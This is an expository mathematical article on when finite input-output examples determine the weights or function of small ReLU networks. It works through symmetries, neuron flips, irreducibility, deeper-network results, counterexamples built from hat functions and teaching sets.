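# Whether a few input-output examples determine a small ReLU network's weights, and what that shows about the rule it has learned

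## What does it mean for examples to pin down a network's weights?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Each training example pairs an input with a desired output, and training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. In a large network, many settings of the weights usually fit the same examples about equally well, and the setting that training reaches depends on the starting point and partly on chance. But with few neurons and well-placed examples, only one setting may fit, apart from changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same for every input.

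Mathematicians call this problem identifiability. The results of the 1990s concerned networks with smooth activation functions and assumed that the network's output is known for every possible input. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc point out in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) that this is impossible in practice. A finite list of examples provides much less information. *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) describes the research on finite lists as limited and notes that work on ReLU networks has mostly dealt with whole regions of inputs instead.

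### The network and its parameters

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z). It passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network with one layer of hidden neurons and a single output computes

f(x) = c + a₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙ ReLU(wₙ·x + bₙ).

Here x is the input, which may be one number or several, and n is the number of hidden neurons. Neuron k multiplies each number in x by a weight, sums the products (wₖ·x), adds a bias bₖ and applies ReLU. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by an outgoing weight aₖ, sums these products and adds an output bias c. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, writes the same formula with matrices, as M ReLU(Ax + b) + c, which also covers networks with several outputs.

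The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Its architecture is the fixed layout, meaning the number of layers and neurons and which biases exist. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, also count restrictions on the parameters, such as a ban on output biases, as part of the architecture. The architecture matters because "only one setting fits" means that no other setting the architecture allows fits the examples.

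A network f fits an example (x, y) exactly if f(x) = y. Training on real data seldom produces an exact fit, but exact fit is the clearest standard for deciding which weights the examples rule out.

Each neuron is either off (output zero) or on (output a straight-line function of x), so the graph of f consists of straight pieces. They meet at kinks, where the slope changes because a neuron switches on or off. With a single input, neuron k has its kink at x = −bₖ/wₖ, and the slope of f changes there by aₖ|wₖ|, which is a decrease if aₖ is negative. With two inputs the kink is a line in the plane, and with three it is a plane in space.

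### Differences that do not count

A network's function always stays the same if we reorder its hidden neurons, or if we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weight by the same number. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call these changes the trivial symmetries.

Suppose a network computes f(x) = 1 + 2 ReLU(3x − 6). Doubling the neuron's incoming weight and bias and halving its outgoing weight gives 1 + 1 ReLU(6x − 12). At x = 4, the original neuron outputs 6 and the rescaled one outputs 12, so the networks output 1 + 2 × 6 = 13 and 1 + 1 × 12 = 13. At x = 1, both neurons output 0 and both networks output 1. The two graphs are identical, with a kink at x = 2 where the slope changes by 6. The multiplier, here 2, has to be positive, because multiplying the incoming weight and bias by −1 would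 turn the neuron into ReLU(−3x + 6), which is positive where the original is zero.

No list of examples, however long, can distinguish two parameter settings that differ only in these ways. Examples pin down the weights if they fix the parameters up to these trivial symmetries, which is the most they can do.

Each hidden neuron can be rescaled by one free factor, so the number of effective parameters is the total number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters (six incoming weights, three hidden biases, three outgoing weights and the output bias), of which 10 are effective. Reordering the hidden neurons does not lower the count, because it is a discrete change rather than a continuous one.

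Bona-Pellissier and colleagues get the same number for networks of any depth. They hold each hidden neuron's largest outgoing weight constant, which removes the freedom to rescale that neuron, and count the parameters that remain. Grillo and Montúfar show that the remaining parameters contain no hidden redundancy, at least for some settings of every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width two or more. For those architectures, the largest number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the outputs equals the number of effective parameters. Their theorem does not cover a network with one input and one hidden neuron, but we can count by hand in that case. The network has four parameters, and once we choose which side of the kink is flat, three numbers describe its graph: the height of the flat part, the position of the kink and the slope on the other side.

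### Identifiable from what, and among which rivals?

A network's parameters are identifiable from its function if its outputs on all inputs determine them up to trivial symmetries, and identifiable from examples if its outputs on a given finite set of inputs are enough to do so. Stock and Gribonval cover both cases with one definition, which depends on the set of inputs and the family of permitted parameters. Adding inputs or shrinking the family therefore preserves identifiability, but removing inputs or enlarging the family can destroy it.

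A further distinction concerns how far away one looks for rivals. Identifiability is local if no nearby parameters fit equally well, and global if no parameters anywhere in the architecture do, setting aside trivial symmetries in both cases. An example from Stock and Gribonval shows the gap. The function

ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1)

is zero between 0 and 1 and rises with slope 1 on either side. So is the function ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1. These are two settings of the same two-neuron architecture, and they agree at every input. Yet reordering and rescaling cannot turn one into the other, because neither operation touches the output bias, which is 0 in one network and −1 in the other. (The coincidence comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, a source of symmetries beyond the trivial ones.) For each setting there is a finite set of inputs on which every small change, other than a rescaling,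 alters some output. Each is therefore locally identifiable from examples, and neither is globally so.

Most of the theory is local, partly because local questions are easier. Stock and Gribonval also defend the local version on practical grounds, since training changes the parameters in small steps. But Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, whose own results are local, concede that the global property is more relevant for their purposes, which include security and the reproducibility of training. Someone trying to copy a network by querying it, who has found parameters that reproduce every answer so far, needs to know whether they are the real parameters or whether more queries are necessary. For reproducibility, suppose a network of the same architecture generated the labels and its parameters are globally identifiable from the examples. Then only one setting of the parameters, up to trivial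 symmetries, reaches the lowest possible error, so any training run that reaches that error ends at that setting, regardless of the algorithm or the random seed.

### The smallest case in full

Consider a network with one input and one hidden neuron,

f(x) = c + a ReLU(wx + b),

and the three examples (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The function ReLU(x) fits them, with a = w = 1 and b = c = 0. The task is to show that nothing else does.

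If a or w were zero, f would be constant and could not fit the labels 0, 1 and 2. So both are nonzero, and f has exactly one kink, at x = −b/w. On one side of the kink the neuron outputs 0 and f equals c, while on the other f is a straight line of slope aw. We count the kink itself as part of the flat side.

Exactly one of the three examples lies on the flat side. Two or more cannot, because f has the same value c everywhere on that side and the three labels are all different. If none did, all three points would lie on one straight line, but the slope from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) is 1/2 and the slope from (1, 1) to (2, 2) is 1. Since the flat side extends from the kink without end in one direction, the example on it must be the leftmost or the rightmost, depending on the neuron's orientation.

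Suppose w is positive. Then the flat side is on the left and contains x = −1, so c = 0. The other two examples lie on the slope, and the line through them is y = x. On the slope f(x) = awx + ab + c, so aw = 1 and ab + c = 0. Since c = 0 and a is not zero, b = 0. The kink is at x = 0, which is indeed between −1 and 1, and the function is a ReLU(wx) = aw ReLU(x) = ReLU(x).

Suppose instead that w is negative. Then the flat part is on the right and contains x = 2, so c = 2. The other two examples, (−1, 0) and (1, 1), are on the sloped part, which must follow the line y = (x + 1)/2. This line reaches height 2 at x = 3, so the kink must be there. But then the input 2 is on the sloped part, where the output is 1.5 instead of 2. Therefore, no network with negative w fits the examples.

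The only remaining solutions have b = 0, c = 0 and aw = 1 with w positive, such as w = 1 and a = 1, or w = 10 and a = 0.1. These are all rescalings of one another, so the three examples identify the parameters globally up to rescaling. They also fix the output at every input, including inputs far from any example. The same method of sorting examples by which side of the kink they fall on also works for somewhat larger networks, but there are more cases to exclude.

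There are three examples and three effective parameters, but equal numbers alone would not have been enough. The three examples (−2, 0), (−1, 0) and (1, 1) fit a kink anywhere from −1 up to just short of 1, as long as the slope to its right brings the function to height 1 at x = 1. A kink at 0 requires slope 1, and a kink at 0.5 requires slope 2. These are different functions, and rescaling the weights cannot turn one into the other. Two of the examples lie on the flat side, which leaves only one to fix both the kink and the slope.

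The result also depends on the architecture and on the function. With a second hidden neuron, the network can compute ReLU(x) + 5 ReLU(x − 3), which also fits the original three examples but outputs 9 at x = 4, where ReLU(x) outputs 4. With a single neuron and labels taken from ReLU(x − 3), the inputs −1, 1 and 2 all receive the label 0, and infinitely many functions fit those labels. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no finite set of inputs chosen in advance identifies all ReLU networks.

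### Three claims that are easy to run together

Anyone who concludes from a proof like this that the network has learned the rule behind the examples is making three separate claims at once.

One claim is that the examples fix the weights. This is a mathematical statement about an architecture and a finite list of inputs and labels, and the argument above proves it for the one-neuron network. If the examples fix the weights, they also fix the function. Examples that fix the function may not fix the weights, so Stock and Gribonval separate recovering the parameters from recovering only the function, which may be easier.

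Another claim is that the function the examples determine is the intended rule, meaning the input-output function that the person who chose the examples had in mind. Suppose this person wanted to clip numbers to the range from 0 to 2. The clipping rule gives the same labels as above, 0, 1 and 2 at the inputs −1, 1 and 2, but at x = 3 it gives 2, whereas the network outputs 3. A one-neuron network cannot compute the clipping rule, because that rule has two kinks. A labeling error can also make the determined function differ from the intended rule. If the last label were 2.5, the same reasoning would leave only 1.5 ReLU(x − 1/3), and the proof of uniqueness would still be valid.

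The remaining claim is that the network computes the function by the intended steps. An algorithm is a sequence of steps for computing outputs, and different algorithms can produce identical outputs. For example, one can compute max(0, x) by comparing x with zero and keeping the larger, or by averaging x and its absolute value. There is little doubt about the steps in a single neuron, but with more neurons it can be unclear how best to describe the intermediate steps, even when every weight and output is known.

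These distinctions matter to interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes and how. Its researchers normally have the weights already, so a proof that no other weights were possible does not by itself give them the explanation they want. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks that illustrate the difficulty. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all open to inspection. ARC sets a demanding standard for full understanding. Roughly, one must be able to derive a network's accuracy from its structure, without an explanation so long that it amounts to checking every case. The largest network that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers have also put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten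 numbers. They have worked out what several of its 16 hidden neurons approximately compute, but they do not yet have a full account of why it succeeds as often as it does.

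## Which different weights compute exactly the same function?

No number of examples can distinguish between weights that compute the same function. Every network has this ambiguity, because reordering and rescaling its neurons doesn't change the function. Some networks have more ambiguity than this, and how much depends on their weights as well as their architecture.

### Dead and duplicate neurons

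Some ambiguities arise because a network has more neurons than it needs. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights and bias can take any values without affecting the output. If its incoming weights are all zero, its output is constant, and we can move that constant into the output bias. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* (2020), remove such dead neurons before they look for subtler symmetries. They also merge duplicates, which are neurons whose incoming weights and biases are positive multiples of each other. For example, 3 ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x) and ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(2x) both equal 5 ReLU(x), so no examples could determine the two outgoing weights separately.

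A network is irreducible if no network of the same kind with fewer neurons computes its function. The activation function tanh is smooth and S-shaped, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight together does not change the network's function. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that a tanh network with one hidden layer is irreducible exactly when it has no dead neurons and no two neurons that are equal up to sign. He also proved that two irreducible tanh networks compute the same function only if reordering neurons and reversing signs turns one into the other.

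Petzka and colleagues first hypothesized that ReLU networks behave in the same way, with rescaling in place of sign reversal, but they had to revise this hypothesis.

### Flipping neurons

The complication comes from the identity behind the two-neuron coincidence in the previous section, which we can rearrange as

ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z).

If z is positive, both sides equal z. If z is negative, both sides equal 0. Applied to a neuron with one input, the identity gives

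a ReLU(wx + b) = a ReLU(−wx − b) + awx + ab.

The neuron on the right is a flipped version of the one on the left. Its slope changes at the same place and by the same amount, but it is on where the original is off. The flip also leaves a straight line, awx + ab. A network with one hidden layer can't add a sloping line without using more neurons, so flipping a single neuron usually changes the function. But if we flip several neurons at once, their lines may cancel.

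Take ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Flipping the first neuron gives x + ReLU(−x). Flipping the second gives −(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x). The terms x and −x cancel, and we are left with

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x)

for every x. At x = 0.5, for instance, the left side is 0.5 − 0 and the right side is 1 + 0 − 0.5. Both neurons on the left are on for large inputs and both neurons on the right are on for small ones. The trivial symmetries therefore cannot turn one network into the other.

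The slope of neuron k is aₖwₖ, a single number if the network has one input and a list of numbers if it has several. In general, flipping a set of neurons preserves the function if their slopes sum to zero and the output bias increases by the sum of their aₖbₖ. In the example, the slopes are 1 and −1, and the bias increases by 1 × 0 + (−1) × (−1) = 1.

Removing the output bias rules out this particular flip, but not flips in which the constants also cancel. For example, ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2), a triangular bump between 0 and 2, is the same function as ReLU(−x) − 2 ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(2 − x), because the slopes sum to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 and the constants to 0 + 2 − 2 = 0. With one input and only two neurons with kinks at different places, the slopes and constants cannot both cancel, so a flip needs the output bias.

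If the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that any set of slopes sums to exactly zero is zero. But simple rules that people choose on purpose often have such a set. Suppose every neuron in a one-input network is on to the right of its kink. Then the function is flat far to the left, and its slope far to the right is the sum of all the neurons' slopes. If the function is also flat on the right, that sum is zero and we can flip every neuron. The rule from the previous section that clips numbers to the range from 0 to 2 is an example. Both ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 2) and 2 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(2 − x) compute it, so no number of clipping examples can identify the weights of a two-neuron network with an output bias.

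Petzka and colleagues add that such symmetries may matter even when the networks' outputs match only approximately. For example, ReLU(x) − 0.99 ReLU(x − 1) and 0.99 + ReLU(−x) − 0.99 ReLU(1 − x) differ by 0.01x, which is at most 0.02 in size for inputs between −1 and 2, although their weights are far apart. Anyone who accepts a small error would have to count both networks as solutions.

### The complete list for one hidden layer

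Flipping also affects how many neurons a function needs. Two neurons may have the same kink but point in opposite directions, as in 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This function has slope −1 on the left and 2 on the right, and a single neuron cannot compute it because one side of a single neuron is always flat. So an opposite pair is not always wasteful. But it can be, as Petzka and colleagues show with a network of six neurons that contains no dead or duplicate neurons and still outputs zero everywhere:

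ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) − ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y).

Each pair computes a plain linear function, and x + y − (x + y) = 0.

*Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* gives an exact test. First remove the dead neurons and merge the duplicates, then count the opposite pairs.

- With no opposite pair, the network is irreducible, since every kink needs a neuron of its own.
- With one pair, it is reducible exactly when one member of the pair, alone or together with some of the unpaired neurons, has slopes that sum to zero.
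- With two pairs, it is reducible exactly when one can pick a member of each pair, and possibly some unpaired neurons, so that the slopes sum to a multiple of the incoming weights of some neuron in the network (zero counts as a multiple).
- With three or more pairs, it is always reducible.

In the last case, we can turn each pair into one neuron plus a straight line, add the lines together, and build the total line from two neurons. Three pairs then need five neurons instead of six. If the network has one input, even two pairs are too many, because the slopes are single numbers and any number is a multiple of any nonzero number.

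The network 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) illustrates the test. It has one opposite pair, and the slopes of its first and last neurons, 2 and −2, sum to zero. Flipping those two neurons gives 3 ReLU(−x) − 2 ReLU(1 − x) + 2, which has two neurons instead of three. The outputs still agree. For example, both networks output 2 at x = 3 and 1 at x = −1.

Two irreducible networks, each with all its kinks at different places, compute the same function exactly when reordering, rescaling and flips that satisfy the zero-sum condition turn one into the other. *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* states the result in this form and derives it from a theorem of Petzka and colleagues. The main idea of the proof is that near a point on only one neuron's kink, every other neuron is linear, so nothing can cancel the change of slope. Two networks with the same function must therefore have the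 same kinks with the same slope changes, and their neurons match up one to one. Matched neurons can differ only in scale and direction, and the linear terms left over from pairs that point in opposite directions must cancel.

If no set of neurons satisfies the zero-sum condition, the function identifies the parameters. With ten hidden neurons, a computer can easily check all 1,023 nonempty sets.

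An opposite pair in an irreducible network makes flips easier, because the pair can absorb the line that a flip leaves behind. For instance, 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 5 ReLU(x − 1) is irreducible and equals 7 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(−x) + 5 ReLU(1 − x) − 5. Only the last neuron has flipped, and the pair's output weights have changed to add the leftover 5x. The general theorem of Petzka and colleagues also covers these networks. In it, all such lines are combined into one linear function, which flips can change.

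### Deeper networks can be identifiable

With more hidden layers, a neuron's input is itself a function with kinks, and this gives the output more structure. Take two inputs, x and y, and the network

ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1).

The first-layer neurons have their kinks on the lines x = 0 and y = 0. The second-layer neuron has its kink where ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) = 1. Where both inputs are positive, this is the diagonal line x + y = 1. Where x is negative, ReLU(x) is zero and the kink is the horizontal line y = 1. Where y is negative, it is the vertical line x = 1. The second-layer kink therefore bends where it crosses the first-layer kinks, and the bends show which neuron comes later. Parts of the first-layer kinks don't appear in the output. Near x = 0, y = 0.5, for example, the second-layer neuron is off, so the output is zero on both sides of the line x = 0.

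If enough of these crossings are visible, one can work out the weights layer by layer. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert used this kind of geometry in 2020. According to Grillo and Montúfar, they proved that if no layer is wider than the one before it, and the input and hidden layers all have width at least two, then some open set of parameters is identifiable among generic parameters. Any sufficiently small change to weights in an open set keeps them in the set, so the result does not depend on exact coincidences. "Among generic parameters" means that the theorem does not consider alternative weights that contain exact coincidences.

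Grillo and Montúfar removed both restrictions in May 2026. They prove that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of parameters that are identifiable from the function, even when all other parameters are considered as alternatives. They construct weights for which the kinks of neighbouring layers all cross and remain visible within a bounded region of inputs, and show that small changes to the weights preserve this. This proves identifiability among generic parameters. The remaining alternatives are weights with exact coincidences, which produce a lower-dimensional family of functions that cannot include every function the open set produces.

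Exact coincidences can make it impossible to tell from the function which layer produced a kink. Grillo and Montúfar describe a function of two inputs with kinks along three rays from a single point. For each ray, they give weights that compute this function with that ray coming from the first hidden layer and the other two from the second.

The theorem also doesn't cover architectures with an input or hidden layer of width one. Everything after such a layer depends on a single number, so the kinks of later neurons cannot cross in the required way. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of these architectures have no identifiable parameters, though they call the conjecture somewhat speculative.

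### Deeper networks can also be irreducible and not identifiable

The title *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* means that most architectures have some identifiable weight settings, not that most weight settings of an architecture are identifiable. The paper also proves that many architectures have an open set of parameters that are irreducible (the paper's word is "minimal") but not identifiable.

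A neuron in a later layer can be on for every input. It receives the outputs of ReLU neurons, which are never negative, so if its weights and bias are positive, the sum it passes to its own ReLU is always positive. The ReLU then has no effect, and the neuron is a linear function of the layer before it. Petzka and colleagues noticed in 2020 that two such neurons create a new symmetry.

Suppose the previous layer outputs p and q, and two always-on neurons compute g = 2p + q + 1 and h = p + 2q + 1. The neurons contribute g to the network's first output and h to its second. Now suppose we replace the first neuron with g′ = g + 0.1h = 2.1p + 1.2q + 1.1. This neuron is also always on, and the first output can recover the old value as g′ − 0.1h. The network still computes the same function, although its weights have changed by more than a rescaling. We could have used 0.05 or 0.2 instead of 0.1,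 so the weights that compute this function form a continuous family that includes some arbitrarily close to the original, which means the parameters are not even locally identifiable.

The pair is not redundant either, since g and h vary independently and one neuron cannot supply both. Even a network with one output may need two always-on neurons. Petzka and colleagues give the example of p − q, which is positive for some inputs and negative for others, whereas a single ReLU neuron can only raise the output or only lower it.

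Grillo and Montúfar prove that whole regions of such networks are irreducible by counting dimensions. Four numbers describe how to mix two always-on neurons, and two of them only rescale the neurons, so the mixing reduces the number of effective parameters by two. Removing any neuron from the architecture would reduce it by at least three. Smaller networks therefore have too few effective parameters to compute all the functions in the region. The theorem requires at least two hidden layers, width at least two in every layer including the output, and width at least four in the last hidden layer.

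An architecture with two inputs, hidden layers of widths two and four, and two outputs meets the conditions of both theorems, which describe different regions of its parameter space. In one region, the kinks cross visibly and determine the weights, while in the other, two neurons have no kinks from which to recover their weights. A network in either region stays there under small enough changes to its weights, since a strictly positive weight stays positive if it moves a little. Knowing that an architecture has identifiable parameters is therefore not enough to conclude that a particular trained network is identifiable.

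How much of the parameter space each kind of region occupies is an open question, though there is a little evidence about trained networks. Petzka and colleagues trained a simple network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, from a common type of random starting weights. After training, about half of each neuron's incoming weights were negative, so neurons with only positive incoming weights seem unlikely to arise this way. But the experiment was small, and as they point out, a neuron can also be always on for more complicated reasons.

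### When separate layers are identifiable and the whole network is not

Always-on neurons can also absorb the line that a flip leaves behind, much as an opposite pair does. Suppose a layer's only input is a number p that is never negative, and the layer contributes ReLU(p − 1) + 3 ReLU(p + 1) to the output. The second neuron is always on, so the contribution equals ReLU(1 − p) + 4 ReLU(p + 1) − 2 for all such p. The first neuron has flipped even though the slopes, 1 and 3, do not sum to zero. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives conditions for such flips in an irreducible layer with generic weights. If the layer has as many always-on neurons as inputs, and at least as many outputs as inputs, the other neurons can point in any combination of directions. If the always-on neurons are fewer than both the inputs and the outputs, only the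 original directions are possible.

Each of these symmetries belongs to a single layer, so examining the layers separately could reveal them. Gegenfurtner and colleagues also construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the full network is not.

Each layer of a network can be identifiable on its own even when the whole network is not. Suppose the first hidden neuron computes h = ReLU(x) and the second computes ReLU(h − 1), which is also the output. The second neuron receives ReLU(x) − 1 before applying its own ReLU. This function has a visible kink at x = 0 and fixes the first neuron up to rescaling. Similarly, ReLU(h − 1) has a visible kink at h = 1 and fixes the second neuron. But the complete network computes ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1), which equals ReLU(x − 1). The second neuron is off around x = 0, so the first kink doesn't appear in the output and we can move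 it. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x + 0.5) − 1.5) computes the same function with the first kink at x = −0.5. Any other position to the left of x = 1 also works if we adjust the second bias to match.

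## Can any finite set of examples identify a ReLU network?

The answer depends on whether we choose the inputs or the network first. Any finite list of inputs will fail to identify some ReLU networks. But if we start with a particular network with one hidden layer, we can usually find a finite list of inputs that singles out its function among networks with the same number of neurons.

The number of examples needed depends on whether we choose them before or after we know the rule. In a guessing game, someone picks a whole number t from 1 to 100 and labels each number from 1 to 100 "yes" if it is at least t and "no" otherwise. If we know t, we can identify it for someone else with at most two examples, since t − 1 gets a "no" and t gets a "yes". But a list that works for every t must contain all the numbers from 1 to 99, because the rules for t and t + 1 give different labels only at t. A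 ReLU network can have kinks at any real number, so there are infinitely many places where two networks' outputs might differ.

### Inputs first: a bump between the examples

Sarangi and colleagues prove the negative half with a hat function, a movable version of the triangular bump from the previous section:

h(x) = ReLU(x − c + r) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − r).

To the left of c − r, all three neurons are off and h is zero. At c − r the first neuron switches on, and h rises with slope 1 until it reaches height r at x = c. There the second neuron switches on and changes the slope to −1, which brings h back to zero at c + r. At that point the third neuron switches on and returns the slope to zero. So h is zero everywhere except between c − r and c + r.

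For any finite list of inputs between 0 and 1, we can choose a point c strictly between 0 and 1 that is not on the list, and two different values of r, both smaller than the distance from c to the nearest input and to either end of the range. The two hats are zero at every input on the list but have different heights at c. For example, if the inputs are 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, we can put c at 0.55 and use r = 0.02 and r = 0.04. More inputs would narrow the gaps but not remove them. The disagreement can also be large, since multiplying the outgoing weights by 1,000 raises the heights from 0.02 and 0.04 to 20 and 40.

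Choosing each input after seeing the previous outputs does not help. Suppose a procedure gets the output 0 every time and stops after finitely many queries. Any two hat functions that are nonzero only between neighboring queried inputs would give those same zeros, so the procedure cannot distinguish them.

If inputs can be arbitrarily large, one neuron is enough for a counterexample. If T is larger than every input on the list, ReLU(x − T) and 2 ReLU(x − T) are both zero at all of those inputs. The hats show that the problem also occurs within the range the examples cover.

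*Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* extends the negative result to networks with several inputs. It proves that for any input dimension d ≥ 2, any number of neurons m ≥ 2 and any finite list of input points, there are two irreducible networks with exactly m neurons that agree on every point in the list but compute different functions. Because both networks are irreducible, the failure does not come from redundant neurons.

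The proof uses two neurons whose kinks cross at a very small angle. With two inputs, x and y, an example is

f(x, y) = ReLU(y − 0.5 + sx) + ReLU(y − 0.5 − sx),

where s is a small positive number. The two kinks are lines that cross at the point (0, 0.5) and form a flat X. Above both lines, both neurons are on, the terms sx and −sx cancel, and f equals 2y − 1. Below both lines, f is zero. So f depends on s only in the two thin wedges between the lines.

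Suppose the list is all 441 points with whole-number coordinates from −10 to 10. At each point, y differs from 0.5 by at least 0.5, while sx has size at most 10s, so no point lies in a wedge if s is less than 0.05. The networks with s = 0.01 and s = 0.04 therefore agree at all 441 points, but they output 0.1 and 0.4 at (10, 0.5), and 10 and 40 at (1000, 0.5). For a general list, one can choose a line (or a plane, with more inputs) that misses every listed point, then form the wedges by tilting two copies of it slightly in opposite directions. Adding the same m − 2 neurons to both networks gives the result for larger m.

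### Network first: two inputs on every straight piece

Suppose now that we know the network and can choose inputs to suit it. The case of one input is the easiest to follow. The clipping network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 2) has kinks at 0 and 2, and so its graph has three straight pieces. We choose two inputs on each piece:

| Input | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

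Any other two-neuron network that fits the table has at most two kinks, and so at most three straight pieces. No three neighbouring points in the table lie on one line, so each piece can contain at most two of them. The six points therefore need all three pieces, with exactly two points on each. Two points determine a line, so all three lines are fixed, and the kinks must be where neighbouring lines meet, at x = 0 and x = 2. The network therefore computes the clipping function everywhere.

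None of the inputs has to be close to a kink, because we find the kinks by extending the lines until they meet. The same count gives 2m + 2 inputs for any network with one input and m neurons whose kinks are all at different places. The examples determine the function but not the weights that compute it. In the clipping example, the flip from the previous section still leaves the weights ambiguous.

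With several input variables, the kinks are hyperplanes (lines, planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts). *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* proves that if a network has d input variables and m neurons, each with a different kink hyperplane, then some set of (2m + 2) × m × d input points is enough to identify its function among irreducible networks with m neurons. This covers almost all weights, since weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution give different hyperplanes with probability one.

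The proof reduces the problem to the case of one input by drawing m × d lines through the input space. Along each line, the network's output depends on one number and has m kinks, one for each neuron. By the argument above, two inputs on each of the m + 1 linear pieces determine the output along the whole line. Any other network that fits all the examples must therefore have its kinks at the same points on every line.

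We still have to show that these points belong to the same hyperplanes. Each of the rival's hyperplanes passes through one kink point on each line, which makes m × d points. The original network has only m hyperplanes, so at least d of these points lie on the same one. If we have placed the lines well, d points on a hyperplane determine it, just as two points determine a line in the plane. The rival's hyperplane is therefore one of the original ones. The slope changes at the kinks must also match, so the two functions can differ only by a linear function. That difference is zero along lines that together cover every direction, so it is zero everywhere.

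The paper illustrates this with ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y), whose kinks are the two diagonals of the plane. Here m and d are both 2, so there are four lines with six inputs on each, for 24 inputs in total. The four lines have eight kink points, four on each diagonal. A rival kink must pass through one of these points on each of the four lines, so it shares at least two points with one of the diagonals and therefore coincides with it.

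These sets are larger than they need to be. The network in the illustration has only seven effective parameters. With ten neurons and ten inputs, the formula gives 2,200 examples for 111 effective parameters. The paper states that its number is not optimal and leaves the smallest sufficient number as an open question.

Identification depends on limiting the rival networks to m neurons. As in the earlier example ReLU(x) + 5 ReLU(x − 3), a spare neuron whose kink lies beyond all the examples can change the function without changing any labels. With three spare neurons, we can add a hat function in any gap between the examples. So if an architecture has even one spare neuron, no finite set of examples can identify the function.

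The theorem also covers only one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the number of kinks along a line varies a lot with the weights, so a rival network may have more kinks than it needs to match the examples, and the counting argument no longer works. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives conditions under which the outputs on a subset of the inputs determine a deep network's parameters up to trivial symmetries, but it does not provide a finite list of inputs. The finite sets it cites for deep networks, from Stock and Gribonval and from later work, guarantee only local identifiability.

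### When two neurons share a kink

The requirement that the hyperplanes be different may look like a technicality, but the theorem fails without it. The absolute value |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and both neurons have their kink at 0. Like 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) in the previous section, this opposite pair is irreducible. Now consider

2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(T − x) − T

for some positive number T. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the rest is T − x − T = −x. If x is between 0 and T, the sum is 2x + T − x − T = x. So this network computes |x| for every input up to T. Beyond T, the second neuron is off and the output is 2x − T, which is too large.

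No finite set of examples singles out |x| among two-neuron networks with an output bias, because we can always choose T larger than every input in the set. If all the inputs are below 100, for instance, the network with T = 1000 fits every example, but at x = 2000 it outputs 3000 instead of 2000.

The rival works because |x| = 2 ReLU(x) − x. One neuron produces the kink, and the other supplies the line −x up to x = T, where T can be as large as we like. Two neurons can produce three straight pieces and |x| has only two, so a rival can start its third piece where there are no examples. These particular rivals need an output bias of −T, so an architecture without an output bias excludes them.

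The larger of two numbers, max(x, y), is another rule that requires a shared kink. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute it with three neurons, as ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and cannot do it with fewer. The last two neurons share a kink and only serve to supply the line x. But

ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(x + T) − T

also equals max(x, y) wherever x is at least −T, and it needs only two neurons. With T = 1000, its output at x = −2000 and y = 0 is 1000 instead of 0. A three-neuron network can compute this function by giving its third neuron an outgoing weight of zero, so no finite set of examples can single out max(x, y) either.

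### Teaching sets

*On the complexity of teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1995) studies examples chosen to suit a particular target rule. It defines a teaching sequence for a rule as a list of labelled examples that no other rule in a given class fits. We call this a teaching set, since the order of the examples does not matter here. The teaching dimension of a class is the size of the smallest teaching set for the rule that needs the most examples. The paper distinguishes teaching sequences from universal identification sequences, where one list of inputs has to work for every rule. In the guessing game with the numbers from 1 to 100, the teaching dimension is 2, while a universal list needs 99 inputs.

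The gap is wider for ReLU networks. With two neurons, one input and an output bias, every function with two kinks at different places has a teaching set of six examples, but no finite list of inputs identifies every such function. The function |x| has no finite teaching set, so the teaching dimension of this class is infinite.

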